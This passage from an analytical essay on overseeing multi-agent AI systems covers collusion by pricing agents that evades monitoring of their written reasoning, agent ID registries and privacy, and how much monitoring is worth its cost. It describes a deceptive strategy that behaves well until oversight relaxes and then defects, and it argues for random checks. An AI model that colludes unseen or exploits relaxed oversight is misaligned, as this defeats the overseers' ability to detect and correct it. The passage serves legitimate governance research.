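The overseer was probably wise to use market results. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring the written reasoning of pricing agents cannot detect collusion. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and a seller can have innocent reasons for wanting to avoid one.

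Neither the study by Keppo and colleagues nor *Institutional AI* tests the full arrangement, in which an overseer sees everything and the agents see nothing of one another. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that trade data, agents protect themselves by refusing to deal with known cheats. Under the full arrangement, only the overseer would know who had cheated, so agents would keep trading with a cheat until the overseer acted. They also couldn't tell whether the overseer was doing its job. A provider acting as overseer may be reluctant to suspend its largest customer, and nobody else would have the evidence to object.

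Secrecy might also remove a good influence, since public records kept contributions from declining in Hu and colleagues' experiment even without individual punishment.

A reasonable compromise is to publish verdicts and keep the underlying data secret. Others who read that agent 7 broke its limit twice in March would know to be careful with it but would learn little about its business. An independent auditor could check a sample of the secret logs to make sure the provider treats everyone alike.

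Keeping records from the agents prevents collusion only if the overseer who holds the records wants to prevent it. The Quebec maple syrup federation is on the producers' side and monitors their sales itself, so they can keep their cartel going without seeing one another's sales.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of a registry

Suppose Dana uses the same assistant to book hotels, arrange medical appointments and contact a journalist about her employer. An agent ID that lets services recognise a badly behaved assistant also lets them combine their records about hers, even if it behaves well. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity, or even the threat of it, could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. If an activity log leaks, attackers can also use it to find valuable targets. Chan and colleagues conclude that linking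 agents to legal identities may not be appropriate for every use.

A trusted intermediary could hold Dana's name and give the services only a pseudonym. But if she has the same pseudonym everywhere, the services can combine their records, and one hotel booking in her own name would reveal who she is to all of them. A separate pseudonym for each service avoids this, but then services can't see a cheat's record from other services. The intermediary can also connect all of her pseudonyms, so a leak there would still expose her.

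A credential can also reveal a single fact, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent. To let a service recognise someone it has already excluded, the credential would also have to give each person one fixed pseudonym per service, much as Friedman and Resnick proposed. Several facts together can identify someone. If a service asks for six unrelated facts, each true of a tenth of the population, only about one person in a million will match all six.

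The third safeguard is to disclose names only on legal request. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can share information about their users in response to a criminal investigation. They don't specify who should be able to ask, or under what conditions. If the rules are too loose, Dana's employer could sue just to find out who spoke to the journalist. Strict rules would protect her better but would slow down genuine victims, especially when the intermediary is in another country. For routine overdrawing, the delay hardly matters, because a service can exclude a pseudonym immediately and ask for the name only if it wants compensation.

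Some honest operators will have no accepted credential. They may lack official identity documents, run their own agent at home, or have an ID from a registry that the service doesn't recognise. In the ten-agent example, such an operator would earn 1 a round instead of 3.

A service could reserve a small part of its capacity for unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, which a service could close during an incident without cutting off its human users. A similar separation would stop unidentified agents from crowding out identified ones. But honest unidentified agents would still have to share the reserved capacity with anyone who opened a hundred free accounts, so the reserve would reduce their exclusion but not end it.

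Whoever runs a registry decides who gets a credential and who loses it. If many services rely on the same registry, its mistakes do much more harm. Suppose 20 services each wrongly flag an honest agent in 2% of rounds, independently. If each service excludes the agent only from itself, the agent keeps its access to any one service for about 50 rounds on average. If a flag from any service leads the registry to revoke the agent's ID, the agent has a 33% chance each round (1 − 0.98²⁰) of losing access to all 20, and keeps its access for about three rounds on average.

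A registry should therefore pass on reports and let each service decide how to respond, or at least hear the operator's side before it revokes an ID. Competition between registries would limit the power of each one, but operators could then choose the laxest registry, and TRUSTe's certificates suggest that the worst operators would.

### How much checking is worth the cost?

Monitoring also takes time and money, and agents may do better if they check less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this for pairs of agents in repeated games, though it covers detection rather than attribution. An agent gives up some of its payoff to find out whether its partner really cooperated, as a buyer might pay to test whether goods are genuine.

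Perret and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring. Their trusting agent starts with tit-for-tat: it cooperates in the first round, then checks what its partner did after each round and does the same in the next. Once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the trusting agent checks in only a quarter of rounds and cooperates whether or not it checks. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.

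In the main version, mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 a round, a check costs 0.25, and a match lasts 50 rounds on average. Over 50 rounds, a trusting agent with a trusting partner spends about 3.7 on checks, compared with 12.5 for an agent that checks every time.

Perret and colleagues then calculated which strategies would become common in a population of 100 agents that tend to copy successful ones. The alternatives to the trusting strategy included always cooperating, always defecting, and a deceptive strategy that cooperates until its partner trusts it and then defects in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common at intermediate checking costs. Adding the trusting and deceptive strategies increased cooperation at every checking cost they studied, although always defecting was the most common strategy when that cost was high.

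Checking less also helps when agents make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat agents can retaliate against each other for many rounds after one accidental defection, but a trusting agent often doesn't notice the accident and so doesn't retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation the most when agents made mistakes in about 2–3% of rounds.

But an agent can also check too little. Cutting checks from 25% to 4% of rounds reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The deceptive strategy probably explains much of this drop. In a 50-round match, it can defect for about four rounds on average before it is caught if its partner checks 25% of the time, but for about 21 rounds if its partner checks 4% of the time. In games with less to gain from defecting, fewer checks increased cooperation.

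The model fixes the rate of checking in advance and doesn't let a partner regain lost trust, so it can't be used to find the best rate. It does show why monitoring shouldn't stop once an agent has a good record. Perret and colleagues compare the deceptive strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Random checks are a good defence because the agent can't predict when it is safe to cheat.

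Suppose the provider of the shared service checks each agent with probability q in every round, never makes a mistake, and permanently excludes any agent it catches. By the earlier condition, δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), q must be at least (1 − δ)/δ to deter defection. If a check costs 1, checking all ten agents in every round costs 10, half of what the group gains from cooperation. At δ = 0.95, the provider needs to check each agent in only 5.3% of rounds, at an average cost of about 0.5 a round. At δ = 0.6, it needs to check each agent in 67% of rounds, which costs an average of 6.7 a round.

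Patient operators can therefore have cheaper and less intrusive monitoring. However, a provider that keeps only the logs it checks will probably have nothing to show investigators after a rare, serious incident. It could instead keep complete logs for a limited time, read only a random sample, and open the rest if something goes wrong.
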